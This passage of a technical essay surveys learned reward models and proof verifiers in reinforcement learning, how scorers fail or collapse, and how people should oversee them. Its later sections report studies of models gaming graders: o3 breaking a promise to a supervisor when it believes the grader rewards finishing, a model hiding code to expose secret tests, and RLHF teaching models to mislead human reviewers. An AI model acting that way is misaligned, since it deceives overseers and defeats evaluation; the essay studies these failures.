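- a copy of the policy's starting model, which gave every token a score of zero at first but received continuous updates

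The second did better than the first, and the third did best. Cui and colleagues suspect the copy suited the policy better because it had been trained only on that policy's solutions.

After 240 updates, the model trained with PRIME averaged 41.0 across seven mathematics and programming benchmarks, compared with 36.9 for a model trained on checked answers alone. With three other training algorithms, the gain was between 1.7 and 3.6 points. PRIME reached the same training reward in 40% as many updates, but each update takes more computation because it also trains the PRM.

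These results measure how accurately the PRM distinguishes solutions with right final answers from those with wrong ones, not how well it judges individual steps. If a solution reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning, PRIME treats it as a good example, and continuous updating repeats that mistake on fresh data.

### Teaching a verifier to grade proofs

A proof often has no final answer to compare with a key. Formal proof checkers don't need one, but they only work on proofs written in a formal language. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to grade proofs in ordinary language, then used its grades to train a model that writes such proofs. As that model improved, they retrained the grader.

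They collected 17,503 competition problems and had an existing model write proofs. Mathematicians gave a sample of the proofs one of three scores: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound argument with minor errors or gaps, and 0 for a fatal flaw. The verifier then learned to write an analysis that lists any faults and ends with a score. Its reward was

score reward = 1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|

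provided that the analysis followed the required format.

A serious flaw in this reward is that it does not penalise invented faults when the score is correct. Suppose an expert gave a proof 0 because it assumes what it sets out to prove. A verifier that also gives 0, but cites an algebraic mistake that is not there, earns the full reward. A writer that relied on this analysis would try to repair the wrong part of the proof.

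Shao and colleagues therefore had experts score the verifier's analyses as well, again with 0, 0.5 or 1, and trained a second model, the meta-verifier, on these scores. It judges whether the faults exist and whether they justify the verifier's score. The verifier's new reward is a product:

reward = format × score reward × meta-verifier's score

An analysis with the right score but an invented fault now receives 1 × 1 × 0 = 0, whereas an average would have given it partial credit. Shao and colleagues trained the final verifier both to grade proofs and to check analyses.

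The meta-verifier could also become less reliable as the verifier changes, since the experts marked analyses by an early version. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes this problem for another model that judges critiques. Its solution is to update that model at every training step on critiques that have human feedback before using it to score the rest.

### Rewarding the writer for honest self-assessment

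When Shao and colleagues asked the writer, or generator, to grade its own proof, it tended to call the proof correct even if the verifier easily found faults. They therefore made self-assessment part of its reward. The generator writes a proof followed by an analysis of that proof, and receives

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-assessment reward

as long as the format is right. The verifier supplies the proof score. The self-assessment reward is 1 minus the difference between the generator's and verifier's scores, multiplied by a meta-verification score for the analysis.

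| Verifier's score | Generator's own score | Quality of self-analysis | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.38 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0 | any | 0.76 |

With an accurate verifier, admitting that a proof has failed earns more than claiming it succeeded, and fixing the proof earns much more than either. But the last row also covers the case where the generator notices a flaw that the verifier misses. Reporting the flaw then reduces the reward from 1 to 0.76, because the formula rewards agreement with the verifier.

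### Labelling new proofs automatically

A better generator makes subtler mistakes, so the verifier needs new labelled proofs. At first, experts labelled them with help from several of the verifier's analyses. Shao and colleagues then automated the process:

1. The verifier writes n independent analyses of a proof.
2. For each analysis that reports a fault, the model makes m checks of whether the fault is real. The analysis counts as valid if a majority of the checks confirm it.
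3. If at least k of the analyses with the lowest score are valid, the proof gets that score.
4. If no analysis contains a confirmed fault, the proof gets 1. In all other cases, the developers discard the proof or send it to an expert.

Suppose n = 8, m = 5 and k = 2, and the main step of a proof by induction fails between the first case and the second. Four analyses report no errors and give the proof 1. One gives it 0.5 for a missing detail. Three give it 0, two for the failed step and one for an algebraic error that does not exist. The checks confirm the two analyses of the failed step by 5 to 0 and 4 to 1, but reject the algebraic complaint by 4 to 1. The proof gets 0 because that is the lowest score and two analyses that gave it are valid, even though half of the analyses reported no errors.

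If only one analysis had flagged the failed step, the proof would have gone to an expert or been left out of the training data. If none had flagged it, and the checks had rejected the other reported problems, the proof would have been labelled 1.

More analyses help with faults that are hard to see. Suppose each analysis has a 10% chance of finding a particular fatal flaw, the checks always confirm it, and there are no false alarms. With k = 2, the outcomes would be

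| Analyses | Label of 0 | No label | Label of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 19% | 38% | 43% |
| 64 | 99.0% | 0.8% | 0.1% |

This calculation depends on every flaw being equally easy to find. If the verifier finds half of all flaws 20% of the time and never finds the other half, its average detection rate is still 10%. With 64 analyses per proof, the rule would then give about half of the flawed proofs a label of 1, and more analyses would not help.

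In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels replaced all human labels. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with experts in quality checks, but they give no figure.

### Who marked the results

Several of the reported improvements are scores from the system's own models.

| Result | Who judged it |
|---|---|
| Average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 | The meta-verifier |
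| Better proofs than GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 in-house problems | The final verifier, by majority over 8 analyses |
| Better proofs after repeated revision, on 31 problems shortlisted for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) | The final verifier, by majority over 32 analyses |
| 118 out of 120 points on Putnam 2024 | Mathematical experts |
| Five of six problems solved at IMO 2025 | Mathematical experts |
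| Four of six problems solved, and part of another, at the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad | Mathematical experts |

The score that rose from 0.85 to 0.96 is only a proxy for the quality of the verifier's analyses. The verifier had been trained to satisfy the meta-verifier, so the score could have risen because the analyses improved or because they fooled the meta-verifier more often. The verifier's proof scores remained as accurate as before, so it did not become worse at grading. An expert could mark analyses from before and after the change to show whether they improved.

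The comparison on the in-house problems has a similar weakness, because only DeepSeekMath-V2, of the three models compared, had learned to write proofs that this line of verifiers accepts.

The competition results are much stronger evidence for both the verifier and the generator. For each problem, the search began with 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each. In every round it took the 64 best-scoring proofs, paired each with eight analyses, and wrote a revised proof for each pair. It stopped when a proof passed all 64 analyses, or after 16 rounds. This gave the search many chances to exploit the verifier's errors, and a common exploitable error would probably have led it to a false proof. Experts found 11 of the 12 Putnam proofs completely correct and only minor errors in the other. The highest human score on that exam was 90 out of 120.

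When the system did not fully solve a problem, it usually identified the real faults in its own proof. However, the three contests contain only 24 problems, all of a kind the verifier had trained on. The hardest problems in IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 that experts also marked, remained difficult for the system.

### Mistakes that every verifier makes

Running the verifier 64 times reduces random oversights, but the 64 results are not independent. The models in the system are also closely related. Shao and colleagues initialised the generator from the verifier in each round, and from the second round on they initialised the verifier from a model trained to both write and check proofs. In the competition experiments, a single model did both.

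If that model has wrongly learned that a theorem holds without one of its conditions, it may use the theorem in a proof, accept it when analysing the proof and reject any objection to it. The labelling rule also checks only analyses that report a fault, so it can catch a false alarm but not a missed flaw. If every analysis misses a flaw, the proof is labelled 1 and the next verifier learns to accept the flaw.

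Studies of other verifiers suggest which mistakes these might be. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) examined 17 solutions on which its verifier disagreed with GPT-5.4. The verifier was wrong about 13 of them, and in 10 cases it had accepted a solution that left out an important step. Most of those solutions used an approach that could plausibly have worked. A generator trained against such a verifier might learn to leave out the steps it cannot prove.

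*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) tested verifiers on 21 research-level proofs, 10 of them invalid. The baseline verifiers missed the flawed statements in the invalid proofs and rejected some valid proofs for pedantic reasons. A system that checked each step separately found the fatal flaw in all 10 invalid proofs and accepted 8 of the 11 valid ones. It rejected one valid proof because it applied a definition literally, while the human expert relied on an unstated convention. The set is small, but the results suggest that changing how a model checks a proof can reveal errors that repeating the same check does not.

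### How joint training collapses

Updating the scorer and the policy together can also create new ways to gain reward. In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one model both to write programs and to compare pairs of them. Test cases determined which programs were correct, and the model had to score each program in a pair close to 1 if it was correct and close to 0 if not. *V1* describes two ways this training can collapse.

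In the first, the model gives every program a score of about 0.5. If the reward is 1 minus the error, a score of 0.5 always earns 0.5. A model that cannot yet judge programs would average the same by guessing between 0 and 1, so it gains nothing by giving a more definite score. Singh and colleagues give no reward unless the score is within 0.2 of the truth, so 0.5 earns nothing.

In the second, the model writes empty or obviously wrong programs because these are easy to judge. On problems it cannot solve, all its attempts score zero for correctness, so little may stop this drift. Singh and colleagues train the model's judgement only on pairs with at least one correct program, so it gets no reward for recognising two empty ones.

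With these safeguards, training on comparisons of the model's current programs gave better results on all three benchmarks than training on programs that the starting model had written in advance. The share of problems for which the model wrote a correct program at the first attempt was also 2.7 to 8.7 percentage points higher than with ordinary reinforcement learning.

A third kind of collapse happens when a model supplies its own labels. TTRL, for example, treats the majority answer among a model's attempts as correct. *Co-RL* (2026) reports that training increasingly reinforced wrong majorities, so the labels became less accurate and performance eventually dropped sharply. When two models from different families labelled each other's answers instead, training remained stable, and both ended about 22 percentage points higher on a standard set of maths problems. *Reward Hacking in the Era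 of Large Models* (2026) warns that a scorer and policy that adapt to each other without outside evidence can settle on shared shortcuts.

DeepSeekMath-V2 is less exposed to this problem than TTRL, because its early labels came from experts and because a few confirmed reports of errors can outweigh a majority. But its last two rounds had no new human labels, so errors could have accumulated in those rounds.

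### Keeping the verifier's own training going

Improving the generator does not necessarily improve the verifier. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models either to solve problems or to judge their own solutions, then tested how accurately these models judged another model's solutions.

| Model | Before training | After training to solve | After training to judge |
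|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Training to solve problems barely affected the smallest model's judgement, made the middle one's worse, and improved the largest one's almost as much as training to judge did. The difference between the two kinds of training may therefore be smaller in more capable models.

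Chen and colleagues also had to adjust the mix of examples as the policy changed. When 90% of a policy's solutions are right, a verifier that accepts everything is 90% accurate. They therefore gave the verifier equal numbers of right and wrong solutions in every batch.

The two kinds of verifier error also have different consequences. In *Verify to Amplify*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026) point out that after wrongly rejecting a good step, a system can ask for another, but after accepting a bad one, it builds on the error. They proved that a verifier trained only on recorded interactions between a generator and an expert can accept far more bad steps than one trained on the situations its own decisions create. In their construction, the verifier trained on recordings wrongly rejects a good step early, and the generator responds with a kind of mistake that the verifier has not learned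 to recognise because it rarely occurs in the recordings.

### Later proof verifiers

To reduce missed errors in proofs, *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) trains a verifier with a meta-verification reward that depends on how well its analysis agrees with an expert's. The verifier must accept a proof in all eight separate analyses for the proof to pass. On a held-out set, the verifier reached an F1 score of 82.1 with this method, well above GPT-5.5 at a very high reasoning setting.

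Requiring every analysis to accept a proof makes a verifier much stricter. If one analysis catches a flaw 30% of the time, at least one of eight independent analyses catches it 94% of the time. But if each wrongly rejects 5% of correct proofs, the eight together wrongly reject 34%. DeepSeek's method of confirming each reported fault would reduce those false alarms. Neither method helps with a flaw that all eight analyses overlook.

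*LeanPRM* (2026) uses the proof assistant Lean, rather than the language model, to label each step of 10,634 proofs written in ordinary language. Lean is needed only to prepare the training data, and the trained verifier reads ordinary proofs directly. On four of five benchmarks, the resulting verifiers beat ones trained the same way on Lightman's human labels. Some of that gain may come from training on proofs instead of solutions with numerical answers, since the experiment did not compare different labels for the same proofs. The wrong steps all came from Claude models, so the verifier could still fail to catch other kinds of mistakes from a different generator.

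## When evaluation should not be left to a scorer

Retraining, early stopping and automatic labelling all rely on a trusted judgement, such as the result of a chess game or a mathematician's mark. Without one, developers cannot tell whether these safeguards have worked. Even when one exists, it may assess too little of the task to justify leaving the decision to the scorer.

### Questions on which experts disagree

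No program can calculate which of two research proposals is better. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether language models can judge proposals for AI safety research. Ten researchers in the field scored 135 proposals from 1 to 5, first alone and then again after discussing their disagreements in pairs. In each of the benchmark's 92 pairs of proposals, one researcher was strongly confident about both and scored them at least two points apart. The model has to pick the one that researcher preferred.

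Other researchers' scores agreed with these choices about 77% of the time. Nineteen models scored between 41% and 60%, and the best was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Even 60% is weak evidence of skill. On 92 pairs, a guesser's score has a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points, so the best of 19 independent guessers would average about 60% and the worst about 40%. However, Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, which suggests some ability. It was the only model that improved with more reasoning both when comparing pairs and when scoring proposals one at a time.

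Some of the models' errors are easy to detect. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points, which a developer could discover without expert labels. Models also gave too much credit to proposals that answered the question in the prompt, despite instructions not to focus on this. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points, but the test used only 18 pairs.

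The researchers often disagreed too. Before discussion, their preferences matched in only 53% of comparisons. Discussing them and counting only strongly confident judgements raised this to 68%, and requiring a large difference in score raised it further. The 77% therefore applies to pairs that at least one expert found easy. Baig and colleagues traced 17% of the disagreements to somebody misreading the proposal, which a conversation can fix. Another 44% came from different expectations about what would work, or different views on how to weigh importance, novelty and feasibility. Collecting more labels would not settle this second group of disagreements, and training a scorer on the average label would hide them.

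Agreeing with experts is also different from correctly predicting which research will succeed. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested a related skill by having models plan a series of experiments on a fixed problem. A separate coding agent ran the experiments, and the models were scored on the results. The best model, Opus 5.5, matched the best human attempts with less than half the computing, although the margin of error is wide. The two tests differ in several ways, but models seem to do much better when they can use experimental results to correct their mistakes.

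### Scores that cover only part of the job

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared automatic tests with human review in *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025). An agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large software projects. Its code passed the projects' own tests on 38% of the tasks, but none of it was ready to merge. The usual problems were missing tests, poor documentation and untidy code. METR estimated that fixing a passing attempt would take 20 to 30 minutes, about a third of the time an experienced developer would need for the whole task.

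A later METR study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), asked maintainers of several projects to review code that had passed a standard benchmark, and they would have rejected roughly half of it. Both studies tested models now out of date, so the gap between passing tests and being fit to merge may have narrowed. The first study also shows that the tests were worth running, because finishing code that passed took much less work than writing it from scratch.

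*Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes solutions that jump to the right answer without a valid derivation. These solutions get full marks when only the final answer is checked. Experiments linked the jumps to memorisation, as if the model had recalled the answer and written the reasoning around it. Scoring the reasoning against a rubric for each problem during training reduced the jumps by 71% compared with training on final answers alone.

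Whether the missing part matters depends on what the user needs. An engineer who wants a number may not care how the model found it, but a student who wants to learn the method will. A more detailed rubric can help, but it also has gaps. In the medical experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, judges preferred the trained model's answers when they used the rubric and the original model's answers when they didn't.

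### A verifier that worked on another task

Success on one task can give developers false confidence about the next. In *When Good Verifiers Go Bad* (Lin, 2026), a model answered each question four times and a fixed verifier scored the answers. Training then made the highest-scoring answer more likely and the lowest-scoring one less likely. On MathVista, a set of mathematical questions about images, accuracy on new questions rose from 65% to 73%.

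Lin then used the same method on MMMU, which covers many university subjects. Across six combinations of model and verifier, average accuracy rose by 3.5 percentage points on the questions used for training but fell by 1.4 points on 200 new ones. That fall is about three questions, so it could be chance. It is clearer that the gain did not carry over to new questions, and a developer who looked only at the training questions would have missed this.

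Part of the problem is that a reversed comparison does more harm than a missing one. If the verifier ranks a wrong answer above a right one, the first training update is the exact opposite of the correct update. Suppose it reverses a share ρ of comparisons that would otherwise all teach the same thing. Then

average update = (1 − 2ρ) × correct update

With 30% reversed, the model learns at 40% of the proper strength. Above 50%, it learns the wrong lesson.

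But even training on correctly ordered pairs raised accuracy on the new MMMU questions by only 0.8 points. Much of what the model learned from the training questions evidently did not carry over to others, a problem no verifier could have fixed.

### Models that aim at the grader

A model may also learn to work out what its grader rewards and then do that, which researchers call reward-seeking. This is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves just like a well-intentioned one as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend.

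In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested a model for reward-seeking by changing what it believed about its grader. They trained two copies of the model, each on a different set of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one set, the automatic grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other set reverses these preferences. The documents describe only what each party rewards, not how AI models behave, so they give the model no behaviour to imitate. Putting the same information in the prompt would have been easier, but a capable model might have recognised the test.

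Naming two parties with opposite preferences also matters. In early trials that named only one, models attributed the same preference to everyone else, so a change in behaviour could have been an attempt to please anyone.

The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run aimed only at capabilities, with no safety training. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then needs that tool to finish the job. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

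| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The log-odds of a rate p are log(p / (1 − p)). Højmark and colleagues use them for their other comparisons because a percentage near 0 or 100 can move only slightly before it reaches that limit.

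Before it read any documents, the late version had broken its promise about 87% of the time, so the change in its behaviour came from the belief that the grader rewards honesty. A developer who tested this model while it expected to be graded on honesty would see a 9% failure rate and could easily draw the wrong conclusion. A second test, on falsifying reports, gave similar results.

They also tried the method on harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. On average over 14 sets of tasks, the model increasingly sided with the grader during training, while its preferences between users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law changed much less. The increase was clear on some tasks and uncertain on others. To validate the method, they had trained three models, each to please a known party. The method usually identified the right party, but on three of four evaluations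 it showed that the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader.

The effect may not be general. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This was a smaller project on a different model, so it limits how far the o3 result extends but does not refute it.

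Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a mathematical framework for why some traits spread during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for the same total compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. Guessing what the grader rewards can raise the score in any environment, whereas a trick for one programming task helps only on that task. Developers often add variety to training when a model has learned to follow a proxy, and if the prediction is right, this remedy could also favour reward-seeking.

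Open cheating may be becoming less common. METR had recorded its highest rate of detected cheating for a public model with GPT-5.6 Sol, which hid code in its submissions to reveal a task's secret tests. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) relays a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. This could mean that the models have lost the tendency to cheat, or that they have learned to avoid it because graders punish it. A reference score can't distinguish these explanations either if the model can detect that it is being scored.

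### DeepSeek's decision to avoid learned rewards

DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1-Zero with rewards only from programs that checked the answer and its format. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that a neural reward model may suffer from reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning, and that retraining it takes extra computing and complicates the process. The paper also reports that the team had tried process reward models but found steps hard to define in general reasoning, automatic labels unsatisfactory and human labels too hard to scale.

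DeepSeek used learned reward models to make the finished R1 helpful and harmless, since no program can check those qualities. According to the *Nature* version of the paper, DeepSeek added these rewards only for the last 400 of 1,700 updates in the final stage, because using them for longer could lead to reward hacking.

Later work supports the worry about fixed scorers. Every run by Cheng and colleagues that relied on a process reward model alone eventually failed. The objection to retraining now looks weaker. PRIME updates its scorer on solutions that the policy has to write anyway, and less than a year after R1, DeepSeek trained DeepSeekMath-V2 against a learned verifier that it kept retraining. DeepSeek's original choice still looks sensible as a starting point for problems with a reliable answer check. For proofs in ordinary language and other work that no program can check, developers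 now accept a learned scorer and focus on updating it.

### What people get wrong

Human review is slow, and it can also be unreliable. In the TASTE study, each proposal took about 40 minutes of expert time (four researchers at about ten minutes each, including discussion), and the researchers still often disagreed. In METR's study of benchmark code, maintainers rejected some human-written changes that their projects had already accepted.

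A model can also learn to persuade its reviewers. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) gave people a few minutes to judge answers from a model before and after it was trained on human feedback. The model became no better at the tasks, but people accepted its wrong answers more often after training, by 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and 18 on programming tasks.

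Anthropic argues that some safety research is comparatively safe to automate because an objective benchmark measures whether a fix works, so catching errors does not depend on a fallible person. Its automated researchers propose a way to fix a fault in a small model, train the model for about half an hour, measure the result on a benchmark and try again. The argument is fair, but an agent that tries many fixes and keeps the best-scoring one is itself optimising a proxy, so somebody still has to check that the fix works outside the benchmark.

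### Sharing the decision

Developers can divide the work by task. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) recommends that AI systems work on problems with an easily checked number, and that people decide which numbers are worth improving and interpret surprising results. Within a single task, a scorer can screen candidates, rank them for human review, or decide only the clear cases.

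Even a weak scorer can make human review much more productive by screening what the reviewer reads. Suppose 100 of 1,000 programs are faulty, and a reviewer who recognises every fault has time to read 100 programs. If the reviewer picks programs at random, they will find about 10 faulty ones. If a scorer flags 80% of the faulty programs and 10% of the sound ones, it flags 170, and a reviewer who reads 100 of those will find about 47 faulty ones.

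This advantage shrinks if a policy trains against the scorer and learns to avoid its flags. If the scorer catches only 20% of faulty programs, the reviewer finds about 18, and 9% of the unflagged programs are faulty. Reading only flagged programs would never reveal those missed faults. Setting aside 20 of the 100 readings for random unflagged programs would give the reviewer an 85% chance of finding at least one.

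**Reviewing the top candidates.** In the earlier example with 100 candidates and equal unit errors, adding a second independent score raised the winner's true value from 1.77 to 2.05. A human reviewer could get nearly all of that gain by supplying the second score for only the top ten, because the candidate with the highest combined score is usually among them.

The result is different with the rare bug described earlier, which lifts one candidate in a thousand above every correctly scored one. A set of 10,000 contains about ten such candidates, and they fill the whole list. The reviewer would probably discover the bug but would not see any candidate that ranked highly on merit. It would then be better to repair the scorer and rank the candidates again than to choose the best of the ten.

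**Abstention.** A scorer can also accept the cases it is confident about and pass the rest to a person. Let p be the probability that an item is right, c the cost of accepting a wrong one and h the cost of a review. Automatic acceptance risks an expected loss of (1 − p) × c, so it is cheaper than a perfect review when

p > 1 − h / c

If a wrong acceptance costs 20 times as much as a review, the scorer should accept without review only when it is more than 95% likely to be right. If the reviewer misses half of all errors, a review prevents only half the loss, and the threshold drops to 90%. Fallible reviewers therefore strengthen the case for letting the scorer decide alone, although they also make the whole process less safe.

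The formula needs calibrated probabilities, which many scorers do not produce. Lin used a simpler rule that keeps a training pair only if the verifier gives the preferred answer a score of at least 0.9. This changed the average result on new MMMU questions from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 1.0, and it beat unfiltered training in all six combinations. For one combination, stricter selection raised the share of preferred answers that were right from 52% to 87%. Selecting pairs by the difference between the two answers' scores lowered that share to 47%, because a wrong answer can still score far above a terrible one.

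Discarding doubtful pairs is fine for training, where more data is easy to get. In medicine or hiring, somebody has to decide the doubtful cases, and these are likely to take the longest.

### Before relying on a scorer

A developer can find out most of what matters with a few hundred human judgements.

| Question | How to find out | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Do qualified people agree about these items? | Have two of them judge the same items separately, then discuss the differences | Leave the choice to people and record their reasons |
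| Does the scorer agree with them on this task? | Compare them on about 200 new pairs, usually enough to tell 60% accuracy from guessing | Ignore its scores here, even if they worked elsewhere |
| Would users accept the items that score highest? | Have reviewers judge a sample without seeing the rubric or scores | Use the score only to reject clear failures |
| Does the model do as well when it has no sign that anyone is grading it? | Compare test results with a review of ordinary use | Treat the test results as too optimistic and keep reviewing |
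| Can people check enough of what the scorer accepts? | Draw 60 accepted items at random, which gives a 95% chance of catching a fault that affects 5% of them | Let the scorer decide fewer cases |
| Can people undo a wrong decision cheaply? | Estimate the cost of a mistake and of a review | Require a review before acting |

The fourth question is the hardest to answer, because a capable model may detect subtle signs of a test and data from ordinary use rarely has trusted labels. The answers to the second and third can change as the policy trains, so developers need to ask those questions again using the policy's latest outputs.
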